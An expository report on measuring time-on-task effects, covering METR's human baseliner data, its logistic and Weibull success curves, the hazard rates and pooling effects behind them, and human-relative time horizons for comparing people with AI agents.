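The morning nurses had already taken breaks, so this comparison mostly tests hours on duty. To test time on task, the researchers compared calls before and after a break of 8 to 40 minutes, using only runs of at least five calls in close succession. Here both differences were slightly opposite to the predicted direction. In all four tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

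Fresh and tired nurses gave almost the same urgency ratings when they worked at the same hour. The share of calls given the highest rating rose from 14.8% at around 8 a.m. to 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight, but this probably reflects changes in who calls, for example when local clinics are closed. An analysis based only on the time of day would have seemed to confirm decision fatigue. Studies that rely on the time of an appointment, as the antibiotic study did, are open to the same error.

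Andersson and colleagues had enough data to detect an effect half the size of the one at the orthopaedic clinic, so they should have seen decision fatigue if it were strong and general. But the nurses use software that guides them through a caller's symptoms, which may keep their ratings steady when they are tired. The researchers also did not check the ratings against what turned out to be wrong with the callers. If tired nurses overrated some cases and underrated others, their average rating could stay the same while their accuracy fell.

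## METR's timed programmers: human success on tasks from seconds to a working day

METR chose tasks that a computer can mark automatically, for example by checking whether a program works. It timed skilled people on these tasks to set each task's length, and the same attempts also show how often people succeed at tasks of different lengths. Kwa and colleagues plotted this human success curve in an appendix to their 2025 paper and warned that it is not directly comparable to the curves for AI models.

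The tasks take from seconds to a working day. Whether the curve shows how programmers' performance changes over a day depends on who attempted the tasks, how METR paid them and what it counted as success.

### Three sets of tasks

METR drew its tasks from three collections. One of them, HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. Its tasks include looking up a fact on Wikipedia (one minute), finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes), and writing a program to convert data from one format to another after working out the rules from examples (56 minutes).

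RE-Bench contains open-ended research problems in machine learning, such as repairing a language model whose internal representations of words are scrambled. Software Atomic Actions (SWAA) contains single steps that might take a programmer a few seconds, such as choosing which of four files probably contains a password.

| | SWAA | HCAST | RE-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 66 | 97 | 7 |
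| Task length | 1 to 30 seconds | 1 minute to 30 hours | 8 hours |
| People who attempted them | METR employees | Outside professionals | Outside professionals |
| Their goal | Give the right answer | Reach a target score, quickly | Get the best possible score in 8 hours |
| Pass mark | Right answer | The target score | The average human score |
| Basis for task length | Times of successful attempts | Times of successful attempts, or an estimate | The time limit |

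METR wrote the SWAA tasks because the shortest HCAST tasks take about a minute, which is too long to measure early AI models. METR's usual setup adds seconds or tens of seconds to every timing, so employees did the SWAA tasks in a special web application that stopped the timer as soon as they chose an answer.

The outside professionals had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same software environment as the AI agents. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating, and threw out HCAST attempts where people used forbidden AI tools. People attempting RE-Bench tasks could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

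METR paid these baseliners for up to eight hours per task, with a bonus for succeeding and another for finishing faster than other baseliners. Kwa and colleagues give no amounts in their description of the scheme.

### How many attempts succeeded

Kwa and colleagues count just over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. Employees succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts at SWAA tasks (95%). Outside professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks (51%). The SWAA attempts took only seconds each, so nearly all the hours went into the HCAST and RE-Bench attempts, which averaged about four and a half hours each.

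In the appendix, Kwa and colleagues also report 286 successes, but from approximately 460 attempts, which would be a success rate of 62%. They do not explain why the number of attempts differs. The figure of 460 appears in a passage about HCAST alone, so the other 98 or so attempts may have been at RE-Bench tasks. People attempting those tasks were trying to get the best score they could rather than reach a pass mark, and METR may not have counted any of their attempts as successes. Some of the missing attempts could also be ones that METR discarded for breaking the rules.

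Neither percentage describes tasks of any particular length. To see how success changes with length, METR fitted a curve.

### Fitting the curve

METR used the logistic curve that it fits to AI agents, with a group of people in place of the agent. The curve is easiest to understand in terms of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log [p / (1 − p)] = β (log h − log t)

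As before, p is the chance of success, t is the task length, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is the steepness of the fall. Each doubling of the task length divides the odds of success by 2^β.

When β is 1, each doubling of task length halves the odds of success. A group with a 50% horizon of 90 minutes would then succeed on 33% of three-hour tasks and 20% of six-hour tasks. With a constant hazard rate, its success rate would fall much faster, to 25% at three hours and about 6% at six. For the AI models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the task length at which the success rate is 80% was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a β between about 0.8 and 1.

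The fitting procedure, logistic regression, finds the values of h and β that make the recorded successes and failures most likely. Some tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as building crosswords of different sizes, and success at one usually means success at the others. Kwa and colleagues therefore weight each task in a family of n by 1/√n when they fit the curves for AI models. A family of nine tasks then counts three times as much as a single task, instead of nine times.

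The method gives the baseliners a 50% time horizon of about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues had expected about eight hours, because METR paid people for up to eight hours per task. If everyone could eventually finish every task, about half of them would finish within that limit when the typical finishing time was eight hours. Instead, the baseliners failed about half the time on tasks that typically took about 1.5 hours, even though they had several times that long to finish.

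### Why the horizon may be too short

Kwa and colleagues call the 1.5-hour figure artificially low because they believe a substantial fraction of the failures happened for reasons that would not apply to an AI model.

Some people lacked the right expertise, and others gave up, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. When METR staff reviewed attempts, they saw people abandon tasks that seemed within their abilities.

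The pay scheme also rewarded quitting. Suppose the bonus for success is $100, and a baseliner who has spent an hour on a hard task estimates a 20% chance of finishing it in another four hours. Staying is worth $20 in expected bonus, or $5 an hour. A new task with an 80% chance of success in one hour is worth $80 an hour, so quitting makes sense even if the baseliner is alert and making progress. This is Kurzban's opportunity-cost model of vigilance, with lost pay as the cost. Even without fatigue, it produces more failures on long tasks than on short ones, because a short task is nearly always worth finishing.

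Someone in that position could also submit a quick guess before moving on. People can usually correct mistakes while working on an HCAST task, but they can't change an answer after submitting it. The bonus for speed gave them another reason to skip a last check.

The table shows how many of the failures these problems would have to explain for the true horizon to be eight hours, assuming that β is 1 for both curves.

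| Task length | Success rate with a 1.5-hour horizon | Success rate with an 8-hour horizon | Share of the failures that pay, boredom or poor matching must explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 75% | 94% | 76% |
| 1.5 hours | 50% | 84% | 68% |
| 4 hours | 27% | 67% | 54% |
| 8 hours | 16% | 50% | 41% |

For the human horizon to be close to eight hours, about three quarters of the failures on half-hour tasks would have to be artefacts, even though people gain least by quitting those tasks. A smaller correction is more plausible. If a third of the failures on 90-minute tasks were artefacts, the horizon would be about three hours. METR has good reason to think the true horizon is above 1.5 hours, but the evidence in the appendix doesn't show that it is close to eight.

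The failures also distort the task-length axis of the curve, because METR calculates task length only from successful attempts. Suppose ten people attempt a task, and five finish in two hours while the other five, who would have needed six, quit. METR would record a two-hour task with a 50% success rate. If everyone had stayed, it would have recorded a task of about three and a half hours with a 100% success rate. Early quitting therefore lowers the human curve and shifts it towards shorter tasks.

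Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be worst on long tasks, where the success rate is often below 50% and the recorded length may come from only one or two people. The bias also makes AI agents look weaker, because their successes are counted as successes on shorter tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that accounting for failed attempts raises the AI horizons by 28% to 47%.

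David Rein of METR said on AXRP that failures carry some information about difficulty. Medical statisticians face a similar problem when a patient leaves a trial early, because they know the patient survived until then but not what happened afterwards. METR could similarly treat a person who quits after three hours as someone who might have succeeded later. Rein thinks this would need many more attempts at each task. It would also have to account for why people quit. Standard survival methods assume that those who leave had the same prospects as those who stay, but a baseliner who quits has usually judged that success is unlikely.

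Some of the failures that METR wants to set aside are relevant to human performance. An employer who hires a programmer for a four-hour job may also choose someone who has never used the necessary tool, or who loses interest halfway through. A success rate that includes those failures fairly describes what a hired professional delivers. The failures caused by METR's bonuses are less representative of ordinary work, since most employees can't earn more by dropping a difficult assignment for an easier one.

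### Results fixed by the rules

The way METR selected its shortest tasks nearly guaranteed a high human success rate. Its staff wrote 71 SWAA tasks and dropped any that more than one person failed, which left 66. Three or four people attempted each task, so at least two out of three or three out of four succeeded on every one that remained. On fill-in-the-blank questions, people could also keep trying until they got the answer right or chose to skip it. Dropping unclear questions makes sense when the aim is to time people, but it means the 95% success rate is partly a result of the selection.

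The rules also largely determine the success rate on RE-Bench. METR set the pass mark for each task at the average score of people who had worked on it for seven to nine hours. If scores spread evenly around the average, about half of those people pass, however good or bad their work is. When a few people do far better than the rest, fewer pass. If five people score 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the average is 2 and only one reaches it. METR could have made the rate 80% or 20% by choosing a different mark, so a success rate near 50% at eight hours would be weak evidence of how well people work over eight hours.

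The caption of the human success chart does not list the task collections used. Kwa and colleagues say that they used the same method as for AI models, which suggests that the chart includes all three collections. If so, the success rate is high on the shortest tasks partly because those tasks were selected for it, and a pass mark set at the human average pulls the rate at eight hours towards one half. Only the middle of the curve, from about a minute to several hours, would then measure people against a standard that METR had set independently of their results.

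A curve through all three collections would also combine different groups of people. The participants on tasks under 30 seconds are METR employees clicking on answers, while those on tasks of about a minute or more are contractors working for bonuses in an unfamiliar environment. Few tasks fall between these lengths. AI models succeed noticeably less often on HCAST tasks of a few minutes than on SWAA tasks, so the HCAST tasks are probably harder. But the change in participants and working conditions could add to the drop in human success.

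### What the recorded time includes

People spend only part of their time on a short task solving the problem. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts and noted how people spent their time. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Across the tasks, they spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things they had once known, such as how to set up a particular kind of network connection. A ten-minute task might therefore include only three minutes of problem-solving, while the same overhead would hardly matter in a task of several hours.

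Task length also depends heavily on how well people know the code. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real repair jobs from one of METR's own projects, and the contractors attempted four. The employees who maintained the code had needed 5 to 20 minutes for each of these jobs. The contractors took 69 to 113 minutes, roughly 5 to 18 times as long, and one of their four solutions still needed changes before METR could use it. One job was to write simple comments in ten files, which took a maintainer less than five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half.

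The human horizon therefore applies to newcomers. At those ratios, a repair that takes a contractor 90 minutes might take a maintainer between 5 and 18 minutes. METR recommends treating a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelancer two hours. HCAST tasks rely much less on knowledge of a particular project than these repairs did, so the difference should be smaller there.

Tasks with the same recorded length can also differ greatly in how many people can do them. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, compared multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand with solving a simple differential equation. Either may take a couple of minutes for someone who knows how, but far fewer people know how to solve the equation. Recording only the times of successful attempts makes the two tasks look equally hard.

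Rein replied that METR does this deliberately, because many other tests already measure an AI model's expertise and METR wants to measure something closer to the number of steps a model can carry through. But this means that human success on tasks of a given length depends on how well METR matched people to tasks. A better-matched group could have a much longer horizon on the same tasks without being any more resistant to fatigue.

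### Breaks and fatigue

An average attempt of four and a half hours is long enough for fatigue to matter. Two hours of unbroken work doubled the accident rate at the engineering company Tucker studied, and typists made more corrections over a similar period. But Kwa and colleagues do not mention breaks or any measure of fatigue in describing the human attempts. A baseliner who logged eight hours may have worked straight through or stopped for lunch and a walk, a difference that matters in studying the effects of time on task.

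The size of the fall suggests that fatigue played a minor part. The success rate fell by 33 to 44 percentage points, from 95% on tasks of a few seconds to between 51% and 62% on the longer ones. In the Brazilian entrance exam, accuracy on the same question fell by about seven points over roughly five hours. Fatigue may affect programming more than separate exam questions, because a programmer has to keep a whole design in mind. But even if it lowered programmers' success by twice as much as in the exam, most of METR's difference would have to come from harder tasks, lack of expertise, quitting and the selection of the shortest tasks.

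The recordings could help separate fatigue from lack of expertise as causes of failure. On a six-hour task, tired people should make more errors in the fifth hour than in the first, while people who lack expertise should choose a poor approach at the start or get stuck early and stay stuck. METR's review of 50 recordings looked at how people spent their time, but Kwa and colleagues report no comparison of early and late errors.

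### From measured to estimated times

METR needs a length for every task, even those no baseliner succeeded at. In the original set, it used researchers' estimates for 21 HCAST tasks, more than one in five. The researchers based these estimates on the lengths of similar tasks and on trial runs, often by METR's own staff, that did not follow the strict rules for baseliners.

Such estimates can be far off. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test made from real bugs in open-source software, includes annotators' estimates of how long each repair should take. Kwa and colleagues' contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four repairs rated at under 15 minutes. The annotators had imagined an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the code, which explains at least part of the difference. Two repairs rated at one to four hours took the contractors between two and three hours.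 Estimates may therefore be more accurate for longer repairs, but two cases are very little evidence.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the set from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 HCAST tasks, removed 15 and revised the human time for 26. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but those with measured human times fell from six to five.

Even those few measurements may not be finishing times. RE-Bench alone supplied six or seven tasks in the original set that METR rated at eight hours and that people had worked on. These could make up most of the six measured long tasks, and their eight-hour rating is the time limit people were given. If so, METR had almost no record of anyone taking eight hours or more to finish a task.

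Measured times are much more common on shorter tasks. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR relied on an expert's estimate for 29% of all tasks in the expanded set, but for 84% (26 of 31) of those lasting eight hours or more. About four people typically attempted each task that has a measured time. One unusually quick or slow person can noticeably change an average of so few times, even a geometric mean.

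Measuring the remaining 26 long tasks would take a lot of human time. If four people each spent eight hours on every task, the total would be 832 hours, about a third of all the human time in the original study. The real total would be higher, because many of the tasks take longer than eight hours and some attempts would fail. METR also paid its baseliners for at most eight hours per task, so they had little reason to keep working on longer ones.

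METR has moved towards longer tasks because AI models have improved. According to METR's *february 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used in the original calculation took contractors eight hours or less, and leading AI models could complete nearly all the tasks in even the expanded set. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new collection. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original set.

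Some of the open-ended tasks measure the quality of the work instead of the time it takes. In one, AI models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, they designed new tests for AI models, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. These comparisons don't require a human finishing time, but they don't add points to a curve of success against task length.

Estimated times cannot extend the human curve either. If an expert estimates that a task would take a skilled person 20 hours, METR can plot how often an AI agent succeeds at it. But a human success rate at 20 hours requires data from people who attempted such tasks, including those who failed. The AI curves can therefore reach task lengths where nobody has measured human reliability.

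## Fitting survival curves to human and AI success rates

When people and AI agents have attempted the same tasks, researchers can compare how quickly their success rates fall as tasks get longer, as well as the task length at which each rate crosses 50%. Two groups with the same 50% time horizon can have very different success rates on much shorter or longer tasks. METR's human curve falls more slowly than its AI curves, which is surprising if people tire during a long task.

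### A half-life for AI agents

The half-life that Ord applied to AI agents gives a simpler curve than METR's logistic one, with a possible mechanism behind it. A long task may be a chain of smaller ones, where failing at any of them ruins the whole. With a constant hazard rate, counted in the time a person would need,

success rate = 2^(−t/T50)

where t is the task length and T50 is the half-life, or 50% time horizon.

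Ord drew curves of this kind over METR's charts for six AI agents. His curves have one adjustable number per agent, while the logistic curves have two. They fitted some agents better than the logistic curves did and others worse. The comparison was informal, and he called for a proper statistical test.

A constant hazard rate also implies that the 80% time horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, of the half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model in METR's data at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to 0.32, given the noise. But the ratio was between 0.17 and 0.25 across the AI models that Kwa and colleagues tested, so all of them failed at short tasks more often than they would under a constant hazard rate.

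Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, tried the half-life curve on different tasks, taken from a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a program. The data covered 3,840 attempts at 50 problems by AI models in 26 configurations. They measured each problem's human time from the five fastest solvers, counting from when the site published the problem.

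If success falls exponentially, plotting the logarithm of the success rate against human time gives a straight line. Holmes and Schmitt grouped the data into bins and found that a straight line typically accounted for 92% of the variation between bins in the 22 configurations with the best coverage. They call this moderate support, but averaging within bins makes the fit look better. They also point out that a Project Euler problem often depends on one mathematical insight rather than a long series of error-free steps, so an exponential curve can appear even where a chain of subtasks is unlikely to explain it.

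The human curve was a clearer exception to the half-life. On METR's chart, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of 1.5 hours and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. With a constant hazard rate and a half-life of 1.5 hours, the success rate would be 6.25% at six hours (four half-lives) and about 0.4% at 12 hours (eight half-lives). People therefore succeeded at least 50 times as often at 12 hours as a constant hazard rate implies. The first version of the paper and Ord's website list the two rates as 12.5% and 6.25%, which are too high and make the difference at 12 hours only about threefold. The evidence at that length is thin, however, because METR paid people for at most eight hours per task.

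### Letting the hazard rate change

A Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis, allows the hazard rate to rise or fall. Its usual form is

success rate = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

where s sets the time scale and κ, the shape parameter, sets how the hazard rate changes. At the 50% time horizon the success rate is one half, so (T50/s)^κ must equal ln 2. Substituting for s gives

success rate = 2^(−(t/T50)^κ)

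When κ is 1, this is the half-life curve. The hazard rate is proportional to t^(κ−1), so each doubling of t multiplies it by 2^(κ−1). With each doubling, the hazard rate rises by 41% if κ is 1.5, falls by 24% if κ is 0.6, and falls by 35% if κ is 0.37.

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted Weibull curves to METR's data. According to Zhao, Hamilton found a κ of about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading AI models. The AI values are consistent with METR's 80% horizons, which are four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons. On a Weibull curve, that ratio corresponds to a κ between about 0.6 and 0.8.

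The table shows what these values mean for three groups that all have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours.

| Task length | Success with κ = 0.37 (people) | Success with κ = 0.6 (many AI models) | Success with κ = 1 (constant hazard rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 78% | 87% | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 63% | 70% | 79% |
| 1.5 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 hours | 41% | 35% | 25% |
| 6 hours | 31% | 20% | 6% |
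| 12 hours | 22% | 9% | 0.4% |

If people and an AI model had the same 50% horizon, people's lower κ would make them more likely to succeed at a 12-hour task but less likely to succeed at a six-minute one.

Ord gave up the constant hazard rate because κ was below 1 by a statistically significant margin for every AI model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since the Weibull curve includes the half-life curve as a special case and will always fit at least as well.

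Ord also noticed that κ hardly changed as AI models improved. Newer models had a lower hazard rate at every task length, which stretches the curve to the right without changing its shape. METR's horizons fit this pattern, since Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204.

Values of κ for individual models are less reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 had a very long 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, so Ord expected it to have a low, human-like κ. Instead, the fitted value was close to those of other AI models, and he could not explain why. Noise may be the reason, since METR's estimate of the model's 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

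### The conflict with fatigue

The human fit is hard to believe as a description of one person's working day. With a κ of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, it implies that a worker has a 45% chance of failing in the first hour, but only a 6% chance of failing in the eighth if they get that far. Studies that follow people through long periods of work find no comparable improvement. Accident risk rises towards the end of a long shift, and exam candidates' accuracy keeps falling for hours.

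Fatigue would raise the hazard rate, so a falling rate needs another explanation. Something else may lower the rate by more than fatigue raises it, or the fitted curve may not measure what happens during a working day.

Ord suggested that people may be better than AI agents at correcting earlier mistakes. That would raise their success rate but not necessarily lower κ. Suppose a programmer makes a potentially fatal mistake in 40% of hours and repairs three quarters of these mistakes. The hazard rate drops from 40% to 10% an hour but remains constant, so κ stays at 1. Ord points out that lowering the hazard rate by the same factor at all times lengthens every time horizon, including the half-life, by that factor.

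Error correction can lower κ only if it works better on long tasks than on short ones. This is plausible because a long task leaves more time to discover an early mistake. In the extreme case, if people caught every mistake except those made in the last half-hour, a six-hour task would be no more likely to fail than a one-hour task, and a fit across tasks would show a sharply falling hazard rate. Yet within each attempt, all the uncorrected mistakes would come at the end, when people are most tired.

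AI models provide a weak test of this explanation. Kwa and colleagues examined 31 failed attempts by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later model. In 12 of its attempts, GPT-4 repeated actions that had already failed, while o1 did so in only two. If recovering from mistakes were the main influence on κ, this improvement should have lowered κ, but κ barely changed across generations of models. However, the samples are small, and o1's failures were on harder tasks than GPT-4's.

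Early quitting could raise or lower κ. If a fixed share of people quit soon after starting because they lack the necessary skill, whether the task takes ten minutes or ten hours, success is already low on short tasks and falls slowly after that, which gives a low κ. But METR's bonuses gave people more reason to abandon long tasks than short ones, which makes the curve steeper at the long end and tends to raise κ. AI agents also give up. Kwa and colleagues classified half of the o1 failures they examined as premature abandonment, so quitting does not clearly explain why people have a lower κ than AI models.

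### Very short tasks and uncertain lengths

METR employees failed about 5% of their attempts at tasks that take seconds. With a constant hazard rate and a half-life of 1.5 hours, only about one in 800 attempts at a ten-second task should fail. A κ of 0.37 implies a failure rate of 6.5%, much closer to the observed 5%. If the human fit included these tasks, a few slips or misread questions could explain much of the low κ.

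METR (2026), in a research note on its modelling assumptions, showed that the AI curves are similarly sensitive. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally failed at tasks that should have been very easy for it. When METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the model's fitted curve became much steeper. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only turned failures into successes.

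Errors in task length also flatten the curve and lower κ, because they place some hard tasks among the short ones and some easy tasks among the long ones. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length. For lengths that METR estimated without timing anyone, the factor is four.

The way METR measures task length might also keep the human curve high on long tasks. METR has a measured time only for tasks that somebody finished. If four people attempt each task, every task with a measured time has a success rate of at least 25%. If the human curve leaves out tasks that nobody finished, this minimum alone could keep it above 20% at 12 hours.

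### Pooling people with different half-lives

The mixture effect can produce a low κ even if nobody quits, corrects a mistake or becomes more reliable. This can happen, for example, when half the members of a group have a half-life of 30 minutes and the rest have a half-life of eight hours.

| Hour | Share of those still working who have the eight-hour half-life | Pooled chance of getting through this hour | Share of the original group left at the end |
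|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| 2 | 79% | 77% | 45% |
| 4 | 98% | 90% | 36% |
| 8 | almost 100% | 92% | 25% |

During the first hour, three quarters of the less reliable half fail, but only 8% of the more reliable half do. By the eighth hour, almost everyone left is from the more reliable half, and 8% of them fail during that hour. The pooled hazard rate therefore falls from 42% to 8% an hour, although no individual's hazard rate has changed.

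This invented group has a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, the same as METR's baseliners. It succeeds at 30% of six-hour tasks and 18% of 12-hour tasks, close to the 31% and 22% on the Weibull curve fitted to people. Two types of worker are therefore enough to reproduce most of the slow decline that Ord noticed. But the group succeeds at 93% of six-minute tasks, compared with 78% on the fitted curve. Matching the 78% would require some attempts with much shorter half-lives, such as those by people who had never used an essential tool.

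Fatigue also may not show in the pooled curve. Suppose both halves of the group now tire, with a κ of 1.2 and the same medians as before, 30 minutes and eight hours. Among the reliable workers, the chance of failing rises from 6% in the first hour to 10% in the eighth. The pooled chance still falls, from 43% to 10%, because the less reliable workers fail early and leave the pool.

METR fits a separate curve to each AI model but a single curve to all its baseliners. Both kinds of curve mix tasks of unequal difficulty, but the human curve also mixes people of unequal ability. This extra mixing could explain the lower human κ, a possibility Ord raised in 2025. Researchers could test this by fitting one curve to a pool of different AI models. If κ falls towards the human value, at least part of the difference in κ between people and AI comes from the pooling.

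### One result per attempt

Fitting a curve across tasks of different lengths does not measure the hazard rate within an attempt. METR's success curve uses one result from each attempt, a pass or a fail at the end. A programmer who chooses a hopeless approach in the fifth minute of a six-hour task and one who works well until introducing a bug in the last minute both count as failures at six hours. Each task also has only one length, so the data cannot show how the same task would have gone if it had ended sooner.

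Zhao's objection to reading such a curve as a hazard rate within tasks rests on a proof. If some tasks are harder per minute than others, and the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length, the fitted κ is only a lower limit for the κ within tasks. For example, a κ of 0.37, 1 or 2 within each task can produce exactly the same curve, with a fitted κ of 0.37, depending on the spread of difficulty.

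Zhao simulated tasks that each had a constant hazard rate and fitted one Weibull curve to the pooled results. The fitted κ was 0.53, although the true value within every task was 1. Hamilton's values for leading AI models are all above 0.53, so differences between tasks alone could explain them.

Repeated attempts at the same task supply some of the missing information, because how often their results match shows how much the tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an AI agent succeeds in half of its runs on one-hour tasks. If it has an even chance on every task, two runs at the same task will both succeed a quarter of the time. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, both runs will succeed half the time.

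In METR's data, repeated runs of a task by the same AI model usually have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if runs were independent and success depended only on the model and the task's length, about 60% of sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share was 83%. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a good deal in difficulty for a given model, which is the condition for a mixture effect.

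Zhao used the agreement between runs to estimate κ within tasks and found no evidence that hazard rates decline. The main estimates pointed to a rising hazard rate for all five leading models in METR's original data. The expanded data gave the same result for nine of ten leading models, but for none when Zhao kept only tasks with measured human times. Zhao also discusses the work of an anonymous team that independently corrected METR's data for differences between tasks and also found values of κ above 1.

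These estimates depend on the prefix assumption, that a short task is equivalent to the opening stretch of a long one, which failed in Zhao's own experiment with chains of arithmetic. If long tasks are harder from their first step, the method can produce a rising hazard rate even when the true rate does not rise, so the estimates do not prove that AI agents become less reliable as they work. The declining hazard rate that changed Ord's mind may well come from pooling, but the hazard rate within tasks remains unknown.

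The same correction is harder for people, because they remember a task once they have attempted it. Researchers could have many people each attempt many of the same tasks, which would help separate differences between people from differences between tasks. They could also use METR's screen recordings to estimate the hazard rate over time on task, if the recordings show when each failed attempt went wrong.

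### Reliability close to 100%

An employer might want to use a fitted curve to choose tasks on which failure is rare, even without knowing why attempts fail. METR notes that some tasks are worth automating only if an AI agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. The choice of curve matters a great deal at that success rate.

The table compares three curves with a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours. The Weibull curve (κ = 0.6) and the logistic curve (β = 0.83) have the same slope at the 50% point.

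| Success rate | Task length with a constant hazard rate | Task length on the Weibull curve | Task length on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.5 hours | 6.1 hours | 7.9 hours |
| 50% | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 80% | 29 minutes | 14 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 99% | 78 seconds | 5 seconds | 22 seconds |

The Weibull and logistic curves stay fairly close between success rates of 20% and 80%, where a study records plenty of both successes and failures. As task length t decreases, the failure rate shrinks roughly in proportion to t^0.6 on the Weibull curve and t^0.83 on the logistic curve, so the ratio between the two predicted rates grows. For a five-second task, the Weibull curve predicts a failure rate of about 1% and the logistic curve about 0.3%. Telling these apart would take many hundreds of attempts at such tasks.

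Ord reports an even larger gap in the fits to METR's data, where the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is one twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but Hamilton found that the logistic curve fitted slightly better. Ord concludes that horizons at 99% reliability are very uncertain.

To compare the curves, METR removed one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest and predicted how each AI model would do on the missing family. The Weibull and logistic curves performed about equally well. The best predictions came from a logistic curve with the same steepness for every AI model, which suggests that much of the apparent difference in steepness between models is noise.

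The Weibull curve fitted to human success rates cannot be right for very short tasks. With a κ of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours, the 99% horizon is about 0.06 seconds, less time than it takes to read a question. The fit may still describe tasks of an hour or more reasonably well, but it is not a reliable way to estimate how often people make mistakes in simple work.

Better evidence on high reliability would take a lot of work to gather. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of task lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score 98%, and its 99% horizon would be measured as zero. One human attempt at each of 300 eight-hour tasks would take 2,400 hours, nearly as much as all the human attempts in METR's original study combined.

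## Using the human success curve as the yardstick for AI agents

METR's 50% time horizon is the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time, but METR's own human baseliners succeeded less than half the time on tasks of little more than an hour and a half. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes comparing agents with the baseliners instead of with a fixed percentage. It defines a human-relative time horizon as the task length up to which an agent is at least as reliable as the baseliners.

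### Where two success curves cross

The essay uses METR's logistic curves for people and for each AI model, written as

log [p / (1 − p)] = a − b log₂ t

where p is the success rate and t is the task length in minutes. The number a gives the log-odds of success on a one-minute task, and b is how much each doubling of task length lowers them. (In METR's notation, b is β times ln 2.) An agent's curve crosses the human curve where the log-odds are equal. If a_h and b_h are the human values, that happens at

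log₂ t = (a − a_h) / (b − b_h)

For METR's baseliners, a_h is 2.55 and b_h is about 0.386; for GPT-5, a is 4.1 and b is about 0.578. Dividing the difference in a (1.55) by the difference in b (0.192) puts the point where the curves cross at about 8.07 doublings of one minute, or 269 minutes. The essay gives the slopes as 0.39 and 0.58, but the three-decimal values used here are calculated from its 50% horizons of 98 minutes for people and 137 for GPT-5. The rounded slopes would put the crossing at 286 minutes.

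| Task length | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 93% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 74% | 86% |
| 1 hour | 57% | 67% |
| 4.5 hours | 36% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 29% | 26% |
| 16 hours | 22% | 16% |
| 30 days (720 hours) | 3% | 0.8% |

GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of 2.3 hours but a human-relative horizon of 4.5 hours. On tasks longer than 4.5 hours, people do better because their success rate falls more slowly, although their lead is only about three percentage points at eight hours.

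The essay argues that 50% success is too strict a standard for calling an AI agent human-level on long tasks, because people would succeed at only 3% of month-long tasks of this kind. The 3% counts all 720 hours in a month. With METR's month of 167 working hours, the same curve gives about 7%. Both figures come from extending the curve far beyond the eight hours for which METR paid people to work.

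People finish projects that take months, but such projects often consist of many manageable steps, and METR's curve mixes length with difficulty. According to the essay, a month-long task on the same trend might be more like proving a hard theorem than doing a month of routine programming. METR adds that its tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work lasting months involves collaboration.

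### Why the human-relative horizon grows faster

By the essay's calculation, the human-relative horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. If both trends continued, AI agents would reach a one-month human-relative horizon in December 2026 and a one-month 50% horizon in November 2030.

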